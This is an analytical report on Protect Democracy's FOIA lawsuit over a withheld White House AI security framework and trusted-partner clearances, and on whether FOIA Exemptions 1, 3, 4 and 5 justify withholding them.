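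The agreement may also have ended the dispute over the preliminary injunction. No ruling on that motion has been reported. Requesters often withdraw or suspend such a motion once the agency accepts a schedule, because it gives them much of what they wanted from the judge. If that happened here, Protect Democracy accepted a slower timetable than it had proposed and got the list of withheld records a month later.

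The government's answer came 12 weeks after the request, which was still quick for FOIA. The lawsuit also led the government to provide a Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy had asked for in its August request. Agencies generally do not have to provide one until a requester sues.

### The letter and index of 30 October

In the letter, ONCD withheld all 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The table compares the records in ONCD's index, as Bot Mutiny describes them, with the four categories.

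| What Protect Democracy asked for | What ONCD listed | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | One document, 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies | Nothing | – | – |
| Documents identifying trusted partners | 28 records, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for both programmes | One draft executive order, 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | 5 |

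ONCD gave these reasons for the exemptions:

- **Exemption 1 (classified information):** unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".
- **Exemption 3 (secrecy under another statute):** the statute is CISA 2015.
- **Exemption 4 (confidential business information):** the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes.
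- **Exemption 5 (privileged communications):** ONCD relies on the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice to their clients.

The phrase "grave damage" does not quite match any level in the long-standing classification rules, which reserve "top secret" for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage" and "secret" for information that could cause "serious damage". ONCD may have paraphrased the rules. A sworn declaration would normally have to explain the classification properly, including who classified the records and when. The date matters because a White House official had seemed to describe the framework as unclassified in early August.

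ONCD also assigned the same page number, 022, to two entries in its index. Bot Mutiny counted that page once and its total matched the 60 pages given in the letter, so the repeated number looks like a clerical error rather than a sign of a missing page.

OSTP's blacked-out pages showed who took part in the discussions. ONCD did not release even the date line of an email, although its own index gives the records' dates.

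### The framework document

The index confirms that a written framework titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" exists and that at least one defendant has a copy. The document is an editable Word file, so it could be a draft, though the date of 31 July suggests otherwise.

The document was meant to cover the security requirements, the procedure for approaching the government and the choice of trusted partners. In seven pages it can do so only in fairly general terms, unless other documents contain the details. This makes it easier to believe the anonymous sources who said in September that basic questions were still unanswered.

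Protect Democracy had asked only for the framework's text, so the index might not include the earlier draft on which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback. Without that draft, readers cannot tell from the index how much the companies' feedback changed the framework.

### The trusted partners

Of the 28 records on trusted partners, 27 are emails to AI developers and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. The earliest record dates from about five weeks before the framework.

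ONCD did not name the models or the developers in its descriptions of the records. The early clearances could be for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, both of which went to selected users on 26 June. Google may also have been involved. According to Forlini, the company said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

However, ONCD described the partners as cleared for early access to a "covered model". In June the officials responsible for the review still had weeks to set the threshold that determines which models are covered. They may have set the threshold early or decided informally that a model counted. More likely, whoever prepared the index in October used the framework's term to describe emails that predated the framework.

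At least one of these records is dated 17 September, almost seven weeks after the framework was finished, so the government was evidently still clearing partners then. This supports Protect Democracy's claim that officials were applying the secret rules to new models, and it is stronger evidence than the group had when it sued. It does not prove that a new model was under review, because Anthropic was also working with officials to extend access to Mythos 5, and an email about one more Mythos customer would fit the same description.

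The date also shows that the government searched for these records until at least 17 September, two days after the status report. The search may have ended around then, so the lack of later emails does not mean that clearances stopped.

Over those 12 weeks, the records averaged more than two a week and less than two pages each. This suggests a routine procedure, but the number of partners is unknown, since one email could clear a single hospital or dozens of companies. The annex to Lutnick's 26 June letter to Anthropic reportedly covered more than 100 organisations.

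That letter may be the Commerce letter in the index, since it came from the same department, falls within the right dates and identified "trusted partners". If so, ONCD is withholding in full a document whose terms reporters quoted months ago, and officials count organisations exempted from a mandatory export control among the trusted partners of a voluntary framework. The match is only plausible, because Bot Mutiny does not give the letter's date or recipient.

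ONCD seems to have a larger role than the order gave it. Section 3 required the responsible secretaries only to consult the National Cyber Director, but ONCD received the customer lists. The lists also suggest that developers propose partners from among their existing customers and the government then approves them. If developers can't also propose outsiders, a university laboratory or small security firm that is not already a customer might find it hard to get early access.

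### The missing GOLD EAGLE terms

The index contains nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, though the clearinghouse was already taking reports by mid-July. There are several possible explanations:

- Officials may not have written any terms by the time of the search. The law firm Mintz still described them as unsettled in August.
- They may have explained the terms to companies orally, as they reportedly did with the framework, without handing over a document.
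- They may have given written terms only to companies outside the AI industry. The narrowed request would not cover those.
- Another body may hold the terms, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Neither is a defendant.
- The defendants may have searched badly.

Protect Democracy can challenge the search, but the missing terms alone will not be enough to win. Courts judge a search mainly by its methods, such as which offices looked and what search terms they used, and an agency can pass even if it misses a particular document. The Treasury's search deserves the closest attention, because the Treasury leads GOLD EAGLE and Bot Mutiny's summary does not connect any of the 30 records with it. In August, Protect Democracy asked for records of how each agency searched, but that request is not among the four categories it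 kept, so it may now have to rely on the officials' sworn declarations for this information.

### The draft order

ONCD lists only one record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It is a draft of an executive order on AI security, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version. According to the index, the draft includes ONCD's discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law.

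The Office of Legal Counsel routinely reviews executive orders before the president signs them, so that discussion does not mean officials doubted the order was legal. The government announced GOLD EAGLE in mid-July and finished the framework in late July, and the only record it listed on their legal basis is older than both. Officials may have thought the order made further legal analysis unnecessary. They may also have written a later legal memo that the search missed or that they thought fell outside the request.

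It is also unclear how closely the draft resembles the order Trump signed. If it is the May version, which he declined to sign and which reportedly required a 90-day review, some of the lawyers' discussion may be about powers that are not in the final order.

### The case since the refusal

Protect Democracy posted the letter and index on its website. In September, after OSTP's response, El-Mallawany had told Marcus that secret terms and criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She said the group would keep using the lawsuit to push for the framework.

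Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November. No later filing, order, hearing date or briefing schedule had been reported by early December. The case number is 26-3064, and neither Protect Democracy's page on the case nor Bot Mutiny's report names the judge.

Now that the agencies have refused the request, an order to expedite it would achieve little. The group also claims that they have failed to produce records they owe. That claim depends on whether the agencies searched properly and whether the exemptions apply, and the written arguments on those questions alone often take months.

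## Can the government lawfully withhold the text of the framework?

The government can probably keep parts of the seven-page framework secret, but it has not yet publicly justified withholding all of it. Its best ground is Exemption 1, for classified information, because judges rarely overrule officials on national security. Exemption 3 looks weak for this document. Whether Exemption 5 applies depends on whether the text was final and who received it.

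The government can withhold a passage if even one exemption validly covers it, so Protect Democracy gets the whole text only if all three exemption claims fail. In a 2025 case about a military report, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that it did not have to consider Exemption 5 for two sentences if Exemption 1 properly covered them.

### Exemption 1: the classification rules

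Exemption 1 covers information that officials have "in fact properly classified" under a presidential order to protect national defence or foreign policy. The Department of Justice acknowledges in its guide to the exemption that a record does not qualify just because officials could have classified it.

The current rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and Presidents Trump and Biden kept. They were still in force on 9 July 2026, the date of the guidance described in ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026). ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises classification across the government. Under this classification order, four conditions must hold:

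- An official with the power to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information.
- The information pertains to a listed subject, such as intelligence methods, technology related to national security, or the vulnerabilities of important systems.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

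The government should easily satisfy the conditions on ownership and subject. It produced the framework, and the subject condition uses the word "pertains", which the appeals court in Washington has called "not a very demanding verb".

It is less clear who classified the document. Only the president, the vice president, officials the president has designated and their delegates can classify new information. Congress created ONCD in 2021, so its director would have needed a designation or delegation since then. Another official may have classified it instead. Someone without this power can still mark a document as classified if it repeats information already classified elsewhere. For example, if the framework quotes the NSA's classified benchmark, its drafter could have marked those passages secret, but the quotes would not justify marking the rest of the document.

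The government's best argument that disclosure would cause damage is that the framework would help someone steal a model. Officials may hold a powerful unreleased model for up to 30 days. A foreign intelligence service would like to know where they keep it, who can use it and how they log that use.

A judge would not demand much proof of this. In *Morley v. CIA* (2007), the appeals court held that the government needs little more than a plausible claim that it followed the classification rules. In 2013, the same court reversed a judge who had ordered the US Trade Representative to release a paper setting out an American negotiating position, which the government had already given to the other countries in the talks. The appeals court found the judge too sceptical and accepted the government's prediction that release would make future negotiations harder.

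But a risk of theft would justify withholding only some of the framework. Trump had already published the 30-day limit and disclosed that security requirements would apply. A spy seems unlikely to benefit from learning which office a company should contact, or that taking part is voluntary. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) also separates the "classified benchmarking process" from the framework, which it does not call classified. Under the classification order, officials should put a small amount of secret material in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest of the document can circulate freely.

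### What does "grave damage" mean?

ONCD's phrase, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the letter, matches none of the three levels in the classification order.

| Level | Harm expected from disclosure |
|---|---|
| Top secret | "Exceptionally grave damage" |
| Secret | "Serious damage" |
| Confidential | "Damage" |
| ONCD's letter, level not reported | "Grave damage" |

If ONCD left out "exceptionally" by mistake, it was claiming the framework is top secret. Fewer officials can classify at that level, and anyone who read the framework would have needed a top secret clearance. ONCD may instead have meant "serious damage", or it may have used a strong phrase without checking the rules.

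The classification level makes little difference to Exemption 1, because even ordinary "damage" is enough. The wording is more useful as a clue that the letter's writer was not copying from a classification marking. A classified document should state its level, who classified it, why, and when the classification ends. But officials can add missing markings later, so their absence alone would not make the framework public.

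### When did officials classify the framework?

The best evidence that the framework was once unclassified is the White House official's remark to Axios on 3 August about not broadcasting unclassified things to everyone. If the official was right, the government classified the text after that date. Protect Democracy sent its request on 7 August, and the rules for classifying a document become stricter once someone has requested it.

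Officials may still classify a record at that point if they have not properly released it to the public. They must consider each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part personally or direct the work. Judges have been fairly flexible about who does the classifying. In *Mobley v. CIA* (2015), the appeals court accepted a classification by an FBI official to whom a superior had delegated the task. But in a 2018 case against the State Department, a judge accepted some late classifications and did not accept others because there was no evidence that the responsible under secretary had had a chance to disagree with them.

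The government does not have to explain why it changed its mind. Protect Democracy could therefore prove that the framework was unclassified on 3 August and still lose. The official also could not have declassified the text by talking to a reporter. In 2020 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that even President Trump's public statements had not accidentally declassified a covert programme.

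The official's remark raises a question about motive because it defended the secrecy as a choice not to publicise something and mentioned no danger. The classification order forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of material that does not need protection. One anonymous remark is weak evidence that anyone broke this rule. But if officials classified the text only after a FOIA request, and their declaration does not address the remark, the judge would have a good reason to ask for more detail or read the seven pages privately. A private reading is far from certain, because the appeals court treats it as a last resort in national security cases.

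Alternatively, the official may have misspoken or been describing the programme in general. The declaration could settle this by giving the date of classification and naming who made the decision.

The government might also argue that a properly classified framework falls outside the lawsuit, because Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information". This argument will probably fail. The group made that statement because it believed the framework was unclassified, and in September it again asked specifically for the text.

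### Does it matter that companies saw the text?

Officials showed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information. Large AI developers probably employ some people with security clearances, but no public account says whether the people who saw the framework had them.

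If they did not, either the framework was unclassified that day or officials broke the rules. The ban on scanning and photographing it would be consistent with the framework being classified, but officials also restrict copies of unclassified drafts.

Showing the text to companies did not necessarily make it public. Under the rule of official acknowledgement, the government cannot use an exemption to withhold information it has already officially released. The appeals court's strict test, set in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), requires that the released information be as specific as the information requested, match it, and have become public through an official and documented disclosure.

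A 2001 case, *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State*, resembles what happened in August. The US ambassador to the United Nations had shown reconnaissance photographs from Bosnia to members of the Security Council. The appeals court held that this had not placed the photographs in the public domain, so the government could keep withholding them. AI companies are not foreign governments, but they too saw something that officials did not release to the general public.

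Anonymous accounts of the framework's contents, however accurate, are not official acknowledgement either. The official acknowledgement test should help Protect Democracy only with passages that repeat the published order. If the framework repeats the order's statement that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days, officials can hardly claim that the statement is secret.

The August meeting may do more to undermine the government's prediction that disclosure would cause damage. If officials let people without clearances read all seven pages, it is harder to believe that every sentence could harm national security. Protect Democracy would need evidence of who attended and what clearances they held. Judges rarely let FOIA requesters question officials or demand documents to gather such evidence, so the group may have to rely on a company employee or former official coming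 forward.

People can also ask the government to review whether a particular document should stay classified, and an appeals panel, described in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, can make the final decision. Agencies do not have to conduct such a review while the same information is the subject of a lawsuit, so this route is closed for now. Anyone with authorised access, including people outside the government, can also challenge a classification internally. A company that read the framework could in principle do that, but it would have little reason to antagonise the officials who review its models.

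### Exemption 3: does CISA 2015 cover a set of rules?

When an agency relies on another statute under Exemption 3, a judge asks whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. Answering the second question mostly requires interpreting the statute, so the government can rely less on its national security expertise than under Exemption 1.

CISA 2015 almost certainly qualifies as an Exemption 3 statute. Since 2009, Congress has had to cite the exemption expressly in any new statute meant to trigger it, and it did so in CISA 2015. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have considered under the exemption, and notes that courts have occasionally disagreed about whether a particular statute qualifies. Protect Democracy would probably waste its time arguing that CISA 2015 does not.

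Protect Democracy's better argument is that the framework is not the kind of information CISA 2015 protects. The law's disclosure clause covers a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" that someone shares with the federal government under the act. Agencies must withhold that information.

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw, a way of exploiting it, or the harm an attack caused. If Anthropic told officials how someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards, that description might qualify. A rule for how Anthropic submits its next model for review would not qualify, because it describes a government procedure, even if the procedure is meant to find cyber threats.

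A defensive measure is a closer match. Congress defined the term to include a "procedure" applied to an information system, or to information on one, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The government could argue that the framework's reported requirements for secure storage and access logs are such procedures. This is its best argument under Exemption 3, and it might succeed for a detailed technical specification.

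It still has two problems. Most of the framework presumably concerns other matters, such as how a developer approaches the government and how both sides choose trusted partners. More importantly, the clause protects information shared with the government, but officials wrote the framework and showed it to companies. If the clause covered government rules merely because companies had commented on them, an agency could hide almost any cybersecurity policy by asking a company for feedback.

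Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. If the final text repeats a technical measure that one of them supplied under CISA 2015, the government could probably withhold that passage. It would have to identify the passage in its declaration and explain where it came from.

The law's possible expiry on 11 December would not change much, because a savings clause would continue to protect information that companies shared before then. The government would keep any valid claim to withhold that information, but the clause would not extend protection to the framework, which never met the statute's definition.

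ONCD's choice of CISA 2015 is somewhat surprising because the government has stronger secrecy statutes. *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026), filed in May in another case, defends withholding an entire legal memorandum under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Its Exemption 3 claim relies on the National Security Act, which protects intelligence sources and methods. Another statute, from 1959, protects information about the NSA's functions and activities, and courts have read it broadly.

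The government might be able to use the 1959 statute to withhold passages on how the NSA tests a model. It generally has to raise all its exemptions before the district judge rules, so it still has time to add this one. It would have more trouble using the statute to withhold the whole framework, because Trump gave responsibility for it to three cabinet secretaries and made the NSA only one of the bodies involved.

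### Exemption 5: did the document stay inside the government?

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies if a privilege would protect them in a lawsuit. ONCD claims three privileges for its records, covering lawyers' advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications. The privilege for lawyers' advice fits the draft order listed in ONCD's index better than it fits the framework, which is supposed to be a set of rules.

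Before considering any privilege, the judge must decide whether the framework is an internal document. The Supreme Court enforced this requirement in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001). Native American tribes had written to the Interior Department about how it should allocate scarce water. The court ruled that their letters were not internal because the tribes were arguing for their own interests at the expense of others who wanted the same water.

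In 2024 the appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to emails between agencies and congressional staff about health-care legislation. Congress had its own stake in the subject, so the emails were not internal.

These cases would make it hard for the government to withhold the comments that AI companies sent on the draft framework, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were protecting their own interests. But officials wrote the framework itself, and the government can argue that an internal document remains internal when officials briefly show it to outsiders. The companies left without copies, which helps this argument a little.

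The counterargument is that officials wrote the framework for companies to use. Trump told them to design it "with AI developers", and three people told Axios that companies taking part in the process would receive the details. Instructions for outsiders on dealing with the government are hard to classify as an internal memo, even if only officials have copies.

The government's case for withholding the Word file depends largely on whether the file is the text that companies saw on 4 August. If it also contains officials' comments to each other, the government has a stronger case, but mainly for withholding those comments.

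### Was the framework adopted policy?

The deliberative-process privilege protects the discussion that comes before a decision, so officials can give candid advice and abandon bad ideas. It does not protect the policy that results. The main case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memos explaining whether the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers would bring cases against employers or unions. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that ended a case, because they explained a final decision. It treated memos that led to further proceedings differently.

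The court reasoned that the public has little need to know about advice officials rejected, but a strong interest in the reasons for policies they adopted. It also wanted to prevent agencies from operating under "secret law". Agencies have a separate duty to publish some of their rules even if nobody requests them, but the *Sears* rule applies here regardless.

The government's best argument is that the framework was not finished. *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) called the document that companies reviewed the "current draft", and in September the White House was still working with industry on implementation. Officials could cite *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let the government withhold draft opinions on how a proposed environmental rule would affect endangered species. Those drafts were the last of their kind only because the proposed rule changed.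 The court held that a document is not final merely because nothing came after it. The agency must have treated it as its settled position.

The evidence suggests that the framework is a settled position. The file's date and the White House official's statement to Axios suggest that the text was finished. According to Nolan, companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials were also still clearing trusted partners in mid-September. In *Sierra Club*, the Supreme Court warned that an agency cannot protect a decision that is final in practice by calling it a draft.

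The rule also covers policies on how officials do their own work, so the government would be wrong to argue that a voluntary framework is not "law" because nobody has to follow it. In 2010 the appeals court considered memos describing which agencies could send proposals to Congress without first clearing them with the White House budget office. The memos imposed no duties on the public, but the court held that the budget office could not withhold its existing policy as deliberation. The framework would similarly guide officials who handle models, whether or not companies have to submit them.

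To win on this privilege, the government would need a sworn statement that officials had not adopted the text, with some explanation of what they used instead when they cleared trusted partners. If a later version exists, the July document might be a draft. But then Protect Democracy could ask why the agencies did not list the later version, since their search found emails from September.

### Presidential communications

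The presidential communications privilege is a greater obstacle for Protect Democracy. It protects communications through which the president and his close advisers make decisions. Unlike the deliberative-process privilege, it can cover final decisions and entire documents, including their facts, so the *Sears* rule does not defeat it.

The appeals court has limited who counts as a close adviser. In *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* (2004), a case about presidential pardons, it held that the privilege covers documents that the president or his immediate White House advisers "solicited and received", but does not automatically cover everything departments produce to help the president.

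The government can point out that Trump personally ordered the framework, and that the departments had to consult the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director". If they sent the text to help the chief of staff advise Trump on whether to approve it, that copy might qualify for the privilege. But Trump told the departments to design the framework, and nothing public indicates that he read or approved the text. The privilege would be much harder to claim if the departments simply finished the framework and began using it.

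Protect Democracy's best precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). President Obama had signed a directive on global development policy, but his administration published only a summary. When a nonprofit requested the full text, the government claimed the presidential communications privilege. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle, of the district court now hearing Protect Democracy's case, read the directive privately and ordered its release. The directive was unclassified, and officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers so that agencies could carry out the policy. She objected that the government's theory would let a president govern by secret law.

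Obama had signed the directive himself, so it was a presidential communication in the ordinary sense. The framework may not be one at all, which makes Protect Democracy's case stronger in that respect. The framework was also shared outside the government. In a 1997 case about an investigation of a former agriculture secretary, the appeals court held that the White House had given up its privilege over specific documents it had voluntarily shown to outsiders.

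The government can distinguish the 2013 case because it now claims that the framework is classified. It could also argue that fewer people saw the framework than the directive, and Huvelle's decision does not bind other district judges. But the privilege exists to let presidents receive candid advice in private, and it is hard to see whose advice instructions for AI companies would reveal.

The government's right to withhold the text depends on whether the framework went to Trump or his immediate advisers for a decision, and on how widely officials circulated it afterwards. ONCD could state both facts in a short declaration without revealing any of the text.

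### What harm would disclosure cause?

In its August request, Protect Democracy also invoked the rule that an agency must foresee actual harm from disclosure to withhold information. The rule makes an exception for information that another law keeps secret, so it would not help Protect Democracy obtain anything that CISA 2015 actually covers. It also adds little to the requirements of Exemption 1, because officials must already predict damage to national security when they classify something.

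The foreseeable-harm requirement matters most for Exemption 5. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), which concerned FBI agents posing as journalists, the appeals court rejected general statements that disclosure would discourage frank discussion. The government had to explain specifically and concretely how releasing the particular records would impede future deliberation.

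The government could argue that officials will hesitate to put rules in writing if the public might read them before the details are settled. This argument is weak because officials had already shown the text to companies, which were free to criticise it, and a finished document need not reveal which official proposed or opposed a rule. The argument would be stronger for comments in the margins, since the people who wrote them could reasonably have expected privacy.

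### Which parts might a judge release?

ONCD refused to separate out any part of its records. Under *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), an agency can withhold non-exempt material only if it is "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material. Protect Democracy cited this case in August and asked ONCD to describe how much of any mixed document was exempt and where the exempt material appeared. Courts presume that an agency has separated the material properly, but a requester can overcome that presumption with evidence.

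The classification order normally requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not, often paragraph by paragraph. If officials classified the framework correctly, it may have these markings. A judge could order ONCD to report them, and the government would then need another ground to withhold any unclassified paragraphs.

The table shows what might happen if the judge decides that no exemption covers the entire document. Its list of likely parts comes from what Trump ordered and from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an account from people briefed on the August meeting. The actual seven pages could be arranged quite differently.

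| Part of the framework | Best reason to withhold it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Title, date and statement that taking part is voluntary | None; ONCD has already released the title and date | Release |
| Passages repeating the published order | None that is convincing | Release |
| How a company asks for a review | Possible security risk in naming particular staff or systems | Release, without those details |
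| General definition of a covered frontier model, including the exclusion of open models | It might reveal the classified threshold | Release, unless officials explain the connection |
| Exact threshold or test scores | Exemption 1 | Withhold; Protect Democracy is not asking for these |
| Storage, access logs and other security measures | Exemption 1, possibly Exemption 3 | Release general duties and withhold technical details |
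| Which offices review a model | Exemption 1 for sensitive NSA functions | Release at least the offices the order names |
| General criteria for choosing trusted partners | It might help an adversary obtain early access | Uncertain |

It is hardest to predict whether the government can withhold the criteria for trusted partners. If the framework says that partners should operate critical infrastructure and have good security, disclosure would cause little harm, because Trump's order already suggests as much. If it lists the exact checks that officials use to detect a foreign front company, publishing them could help such a company pass. A judge could order the government to release the general criteria and black out the checks.

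The government may argue that passages that are harmless on their own become sensitive together. The classification order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that could damage national security. Courts often accept this reasoning for intelligence records, where a date and a place might together expose a secret operation. The argument is less convincing for a general set of rules, but a judge might defer to an official who explained what an adversary could work out from them.

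The government could withhold the whole framework if it successfully claimed presidential communications privilege, which can protect an entire document, or if it submitted a persuasive declaration that every paragraph meets the classification rules. Otherwise, the judge has little reason to let ONCD withhold a paragraph that merely repeats what Trump published in June.

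## Can it withhold the trusted partners' names and the legal advice?

The government can probably keep the draft executive order secret, because it contains lawyers' advice given before Trump's decision. Its case for withholding the trusted partners' names is less certain and may vary by partner. Its refusal to release any part of the 28 records that name the partners is the hardest position to defend.

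ONCD claims Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for the records naming the trusted partners, so Protect Democracy gets a name only if all three claims fail. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, most closely matches ONCD's stated reason, that the names come from developers' confidential customer lists.

### What Exemption 4 requires

Apart from trade secrets, Exemption 4 covers commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person" and that is privileged or confidential. A person can be a company but not a federal agency.

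The Supreme Court made confidentiality much easier to prove in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country earned from food stamps. For decades, courts had often required proof that disclosure would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The Court rejected that requirement because it does not appear in the statute. It found the sales figures confidential because retailers customarily kept them private and the government had long promised to do the same, according to Justia.

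The court held that information is confidential "at least" when the owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). The court did not decide whether a company always needs that assurance.

AI developers' customer lists should usually pass this test. A company may advertise a few famous customers while keeping the full list from its competitors. Trump's order also called for confidentiality requirements, which helps the government argue that developers expected privacy when they submitted their lists. ONCD would still need evidence that the developers actually keep the lists private, probably sworn statements from them.

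The names must also be commercial information. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the Bureau of Prisons could withhold the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions. The bureau argued that the suppliers could lose business if they were named. The court held that this did not make their names commercial, because the information itself has to concern trade or profit. A customer list meets that standard more easily, since it shows who buys a company's product. A judge might hesitate to treat a public hospital's name as commercial if the hospital received a model free for security work, although the developer could reply that it was still supplying a service.

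The suspicion that officials favoured political donors would not help Protect Democracy here, because Exemption 4 does not let a judge release confidential business information just because the public has a good reason to want it.

### Is a clearance the developer's information?

Protect Democracy's best argument is that the records show the government's own decisions, which it did not obtain from anyone. The leading case is *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (Jacobs, 2010), from the federal appeals court in New York. During the 2008 financial crisis, the news company Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve which banks had borrowed from its emergency programmes, how much and on what collateral. The Fed argued that it had obtained these details from the banks, because each loan matched the bank's request.

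Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs disagreed. A loan application contains information from the bank, but Bloomberg had asked about loans the Fed had made, and no loan existed until officials approved it. He accepted that a reader could infer from a loan that the bank had asked for one, but he said this did not turn the government's own action into information obtained from the bank.

The Fed also warned that struggling banks would stop seeking help if their names became public. Jacobs found this plausible but said the Fed should ask Congress for a new exemption. The banks petitioned the Supreme Court, but the government opposed the petition in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (2010). The Court declined to hear the case, and the Fed released the records in 2011.

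On this reasoning, a developer's proposed list would be like a loan application, and an email approving some of the names would be like the record of a loan. Even if officials approved every customer that developers proposed, the approval would still be the government's act.

The comparison is imperfect because the Fed's approval created the loan, whereas a developer may have served a customer for years before officials cleared that customer. Disclosing that the government cleared a bank to use Anthropic's model would also reveal that the bank was Anthropic's customer.

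Judges in Washington do not have to follow the New York court, and their own appeals court has sometimes protected government documents that would reveal a company's information. Jacobs himself cited a 1979 Washington ruling about a government report that would have let readers work out a contractor's confidential figures. In 2023 the Washington court applied similar reasoning to records about Boeing's efforts to get the 737 MAX flying again, including aviation officials' comments that would have revealed Boeing's technical information.

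Under these cases, the two sides' arguments are about equally strong, though the government has a slightly better chance of withholding the names of customers whose relationship with the developer is truly private. ONCD's word "derived" is too vague to settle the matter because it could mean that officials copied a list unchanged or that they selected names from it and added others.

| How the organisation became a partner | Would Exemption 4 cover its name? |
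|---|---|
| The developer proposed a customer, and both have kept the relationship private | Perhaps; this is the government's best case |
| The developer proposed a customer that has since announced its early access | Probably not |
| Officials proposed an organisation that was not a customer | Probably not, since the name did not come from the developer |
| The developer proposed an organisation that officials rejected | Probably, if the records mention it; the proposal came from the developer |

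### Partners that have announced their access

If an organisation publicly announces that it has early access to a model, its name is hard to protect under Exemption 4. Under *Argus Leader*, the owner of the information must actually keep it private. A developer can hardly claim to do so if it has published the name in a press release or lets its customers advertise their access.

Some trusted partners may want to announce their membership, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But one bank's announcement does not reveal another's name, so Protect Democracy would have to match public statements to particular partners. It has not seen the list, so it could only give the judge the announcements it had found and ask the government to compare them with the withheld names.

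The announcement must also reveal the same fact as the withheld record. For example, a hospital group that says it uses Claude has not revealed that officials cleared it to use an unreleased model. Even an announcement that did reveal this would not defeat Exemption 1, because a private organisation cannot officially disclose classified information on the government's behalf.

### Could the names help attackers?

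Disclosing the partners' names could help attackers in two ways. Someone who wanted to steal an unreleased model could look for the partner with the weakest security instead of attacking the developer. Someone planning to attack a power company could check whether the company was on the list. If it wasn't, it might not have used the new model to find its own security flaws.

Both risks are plausible, but they shrink once a model is on general sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, so nobody needs to break into an early user's systems to get access to it. If some of the June emails concern GPT-5.6, the government would have to explain why disclosing those names is still dangerous. It could say that the same organisations are likely to receive the next model first. The government has a stronger argument for withholding names linked to Mythos 5, which was still limited to selected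 organisations after BIS lifted the export controls on 30 June.

These risks matter mainly to the government's claim that the names are classified, since Exemption 4 protects business confidentiality, not security. Judges usually accept officials' predictions about such risks. But ONCD's claim is harder to defend because officials emailed the names to AI developers, and the partners presumably learned that they had been cleared. If the names are classified, everyone who received the full lists should have had a security clearance and used a secure system. ONCD's declaration would need to address this.

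The security argument may also be stronger for some partners than for others. Nobody would be surprised that a very large bank had early access to a hacking model, but a small water company has more to lose from publicity. A judge could accept the government's prediction for some partners and ask for more explanation about others, though judges are often reluctant to sort through national security records name by name.

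### What else is in the emails?

Even if every name stays secret, the 46 pages presumably contain other information. They may include the model's name, the date when access could begin, or conditions the partners had to meet, none of which comes from a customer list. If ONCD blacked out the names one by one, readers could also count them and learn how many partners there are.

ONCD might argue that the models and developers are sensitive too, but this is harder to defend where the developer has spoken publicly. OpenAI said in June that it had shared its partners' names with the government, and Anthropic announced that selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Whether ONCD can withhold the names of the officials who sent the emails is a separate privacy question. The government would normally cite Exemption 6 to withhold them, but it did not.

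The government may also have to show that releasing a particular piece of information would cause harm. Some judges in the Washington district court have held that, even after *Argus Leader*, the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule requires an agency to explain how disclosure would hurt the company's business. A developer could argue that rivals would try to poach its customers. That concern is reasonable for a full list of customers but hardly applies to the date on an email. The government could answer that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids officials to release confidential business information, and that the rule doesn't require it to show harm when another law prohibits disclosure.

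The one letter from the Commerce Department might have separate protection, because export-control law restricts the release of information that companies supply when they apply for licences. Bot Mutiny's account mentions only CISA 2015 under Exemption 3, but the government could still try to add the export statute. That statute would help protect the letter only if the partners' names reached the Commerce Department through the licensing process, and it would offer little protection for the 27 emails.

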